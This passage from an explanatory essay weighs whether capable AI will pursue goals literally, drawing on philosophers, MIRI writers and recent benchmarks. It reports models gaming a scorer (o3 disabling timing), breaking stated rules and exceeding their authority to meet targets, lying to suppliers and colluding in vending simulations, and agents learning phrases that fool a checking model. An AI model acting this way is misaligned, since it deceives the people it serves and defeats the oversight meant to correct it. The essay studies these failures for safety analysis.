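4. So a dangerously powerful system won't pursue goals literally.

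The psychologist Steven Pinker relies mostly on the first two premises. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a brilliant machine and forget to include it. He finds it absurd that a system could learn to rewire brains and still wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, defends the third premise in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a machine that is told to make people happy and drugs them. The machine knows that people are screaming at it to stop, and that its programmers and its own reasoning can be wrong. Because it goes ahead anyway, it must treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a machine that worked this way would accept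 absurd conclusions about everything else, and would break down long before it became dangerous.

He also doubts that anyone would build an intelligent machine around a single written goal. He expects intelligent machines to work by satisfying a huge number of weak constraints together. Thousands of those constraints would reflect what people normally mean by "happiness", and they would count against the drip. This description fits a trained neural network much better than it fits the programs most writers had in mind in 2014.

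In "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives a different argument for the third premise. If a goal is too complex to write down, a machine has to learn it, and so has to reason about what its own goals are by looking for goals that fit together over time. But Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, just as there is none between a person's goals today and in 20 years. A superintelligence would see this especially clearly, so reasoning about its own goals could lead it to take other people's into account.

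Petersen offers this as a hopeful possibility. It applies to complex goals, but a bank balance is a simple one that a machine can read off a screen. Even with a complex goal, a machine could accept that the line between itself and others is blurred and still favour itself, as most people favour their future selves over their neighbours.

### Why knowing might not be enough

Bostrom disputes the third premise. He says a system can know what its programmers meant and have no reason to act on it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, developed this reply in a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Programmers have to give a machine its goals while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it already has goals, and it will judge any proposal to change them by those goals. The programmers could try to make it want to do what they mean, but they would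 have to get that goal right at the start.

An agent can know what a shop's owner wants and still not act on it. For example, a shop assistant on commission knows the owner wants customers to come back, because the owner has told her. If she plans to leave in a month, she may still sell people things they don't need, and explaining the owner's wishes to her again won't help.

Loosemore's argument about breakdown is better than this reply allows, because it concerns how a machine reasons as well as its goals. But it treats errors about facts and errors about goals as if they had the same consequences. An agent that wrongly believes a wholesaler sells soda for 10 cents will lose money, and its developers will notice. One that correctly predicts that a customer wants a refund, but ignores the email, scores higher. So the pressures that make a system competent will remove errors about facts but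 may leave errors about goals in place, or even encourage them.

Language models have weakened Bensinger's point about timing. Developers train a model on a vast amount of human writing before they shape its behaviour. By then the model has already learned what words such as "honest" and "refund" mean, so developers can use those ideas to tell it how to act without defining them first. They still have to make the model act on them.

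Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, restates the objection for language models. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the text they learn from contains both, and that these values help them pick out what is relevant. A machine without values would have to compare an impossible number of options. He also holds that language models have no drives of their own, since their goals come from the people who prompt them.

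The point about options is strong against a machine that evaluates every possible plan, but an agent doesn't need to search far to think of lying to a wholesaler. If its goals come from the prompt, a prompt that mentions only the bank balance is enough to cause trouble, even if the model has no drives. Heylighen himself accepts that systems exploit badly specified rewards, and thinks the real difficulty is getting language models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

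### Barnett's question about language models

In the 2023 post on whether MIRI's researchers should now be less worried, Barnett separated three tasks that are easy to confuse: getting a machine to understand human values, giving people a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, and motivating a powerful machine to bring about the good ones. His claim concerned the second. He argued that GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as a typical person, and that anyone could ask it to. Since some of MIRI's earlier writing had presented finding such a function as a large part of the problem, he thought the problem should now look easier.

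Yudkowsky replied in the comments that putting human values into a machine's preferences is different from putting them into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Barnett answered that he meant judgments people can get out of the model and use, for instance as the objective for another system, rather than knowledge buried in its predictions.

The vending machine's owner could have a second model read each email before the agent sends it and check whether an honest business would send it. A current model would probably reject an email containing an invented quote. Twenty years ago nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, but now a one-sentence instruction to a model is enough. Developers already use language models to score other models' answers during training.

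However, a hard search for high scores may fool the second model, as it fooled the image classifiers. An agent could learn which phrases, such as "market stabilization", get its email approved. Barnett was right that specifying what people want has become much easier for familiar cases. He didn't claim to have solved the third task, and the evidence on it comes from watching what models do.

### Models that broke rules they could state

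METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported such evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. It wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and stopped the scoring program from timing the work properly. When METR asked whether users wanted behaviour like this, o3 answered that they didn't.

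METR found that o3 cheated in this way in 30.4 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another, so it didn't always cheat when it could finish a task honestly. A likely reason for the gap is that the model could see exactly how the first set was scored.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues, tests agents in 40 scenarios that are closer to the shop example. In each, the agent has a job and a performance target that it can reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. The instructions demand the result in one version of each scenario, while in the other the agent is only under pressure to hit the target.

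Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, with nine models between 30 and 50 per cent. Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge the same actions, and the models often called them unethical, including ones they had taken themselves.

A defender of the objection could say that the second question gave the models a hint. Asking a model to judge an action directs its attention to ethics, but it may not have taken the rule into account while it was trying to reach a target. People also see their mistakes more clearly afterwards.

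*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording what agents wrote before they acted. It used 97 scenarios set in seven imaginary organisations, including a retailer and a university. In each scenario, a user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The people who could approve it are away, so the agent should stop and report back.

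The rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the agent had to read. Lee and colleagues also ran each task with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, they told the agent not to leave the task unfinished and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models, which anyone can download.

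| Where the rule appears | Ordinary run | Persistent run |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3 per cent of cases where an agent broke a rule from a document in the persistent runs, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. One agent noted that an emergency option was meant for payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that was missing a signature.

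This is the most direct evidence against the third premise, but it also shows that the agents understood both the goal and the rule, and put the goal first. In 83 per cent of the sampled violations under persistence, they gave the user's goal as their reason. They acted as though a rule mattered mainly if the user had mentioned it, whereas a sensible employee would guess that the user didn't want a payment to go out without approval.

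The scenarios force a choice between the goal and the rule, so the rates don't show how often agents break rules in everyday work. The simulated colleagues also couldn't answer questions, so the agents couldn't consult them first, as a good employee would.

### What separates the models that comply

The models varied widely around these averages. In the persistent runs, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent of the rules in documents, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent. Without persistence, six of the 12 models had rates between 50 and 66 per cent and the other six had rates of 6.2 per cent or less. One of the 12, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so its restraint partly reflects a failure to do the job. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule about systems that understand an instruction, but some systems come close to satisfying it.

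Newer models don't reliably behave better. Among Claude models on Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 showed much less of the deception that Andon Labs saw in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Fable 5 showed some of it again 12 days later, and Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 then refused to collude but still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs had used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as examples of good conduct, but GPT-6 Sol behaved worse.

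These changes went in both directions while the models became generally more capable, so conduct seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains each model. Andon Labs' counts come from only a few runs per model and could easily change with more runs.

The user's instructions also matter, and they are much easier to change. In *Unfinished-Bench*, moving a rule from a document into the instruction cut violations in the persistent runs from 43.6 to 8.5 per cent. TechRepublic recommends that companies setting an agent a profit target also instruct it not to make false claims, coordinate prices or refuse valid refunds. Such a list would be hopeless for the Outcome Pump, but it is more practical for a shop, which has fairly few common ways to cheat, most of which already have names.

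An owner who writes such a list can't assume it is complete. The agent might obey all three rules and still send rivals to expensive suppliers, as Opus 4.6 did. The developers' rules about reading instructions with common sense, which the gym incident also tested, are meant to cover what the owner forgot, so that a short list is enough.

### Whether training produces the stated objective

People who raise the objection and people who give the usual reply disagree about how a system will interpret the objective it was given, but both assume that it ends up pursuing that objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that does as well as possible on its training objective. They argue that the assumption is almost certainly false for any real system, however well the developers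 chose the objective.

A trained model's shortfall can be divided into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of a given size can't represent every possible way of behaving. Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a limited set of examples rather than everything it will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. In an invented example, developers train an agent to maximise profit in simulated shops and then put it in real ones.

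| Agent | Average profit in real shops | Shortfall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The best agent possible | $20,000 | – |
| The best agent this network could represent | $18,000 | $2,000 (approximation) |
| The network with the best score in the simulated shops | $15,000 | $3,000 (estimation) |
| The network that training actually produced | $14,000 | $1,000 (optimisation) |

The total shortfall is $6,000. The last part can be negative, although Maier and colleagues treat every part as zero or more. A network whose training stopped early could earn $15,500 in real shops, because it had less time to learn the peculiarities of the simulated ones. Developers often stop training early for this reason. The total still can't fall below zero, so the main claim holds.

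By itself, that claim is weak. A model that earns a dollar less than the maximum also fails to satisfy its objective, and nobody would mind. The estimation error is more worrying, because it can change the goal a model pursues. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves around them, and so failed when insects appeared on other backgrounds. Similarly, if customers in the simulated shops never came back after a complaint, whether or not they got a refund, an agent could learn that refunds are a waste of money. In a real shop it would then lose customers, which would hurt both them and the shop's profit.

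Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error in 2022 with a simple video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to go to the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels reduced the problem, but developers can do this only if they have thought of the difference in advance.

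Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect AI systems to acquire preferences only loosely related to what their developers rewarded, and think that a superintelligence acting on those preferences would leave no room for people. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but didn't make people want to pass on as many genes as possible. People instead developed a taste for sweet food, which used to be a good guide to energy, and now they make sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody who knew only what selection favoured could have predicted that.

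The comparison supports the claim that training can produce unexpected goals, but it is weaker evidence that the results will be disastrous. Developers can, if imperfectly, inspect an AI, test it in unfamiliar situations and retrain it when it misbehaves, none of which natural selection could do with a brain. Selection also instilled some of the traits it favoured fairly reliably, such as parents' love for their children. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a developer who makes a mistake with a superintelligence may not get another try.

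Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more formally. They argue that a model's goal will differ from its developers' intentions in ways nobody can specify exactly, and that under strong optimisation these differences can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. But as the bound in the anti-poverty example showed, a difference does serious damage only if it is large on some plan the system can reach. Not knowing the size of the difference is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the difference is large.

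If these critics are right, literal goal-pursuit is only one way an agent can fail. If a shop agent maximised its bank balance as instructed, its owner could at least read the instruction and work out what might go wrong. An agent that had picked up a different goal in training, such as closing as many sales as possible, might sell at a loss. Rewriting the instruction wouldn't fix that, and neither would giving the agent a better understanding of people, because it could understand both the instruction and what the owner meant by it and still pursue the goal it had learned.

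The same gap can work in the owner's favour. Andon Labs told every model that only the balance counted, yet Fable 5 wouldn't commit insurance fraud, and Opus 5.5 turned down about 30 chances to collude. Both models had presumably learned in training to avoid some kinds of wrongdoing, and they kept doing so even though the task didn't reward it.
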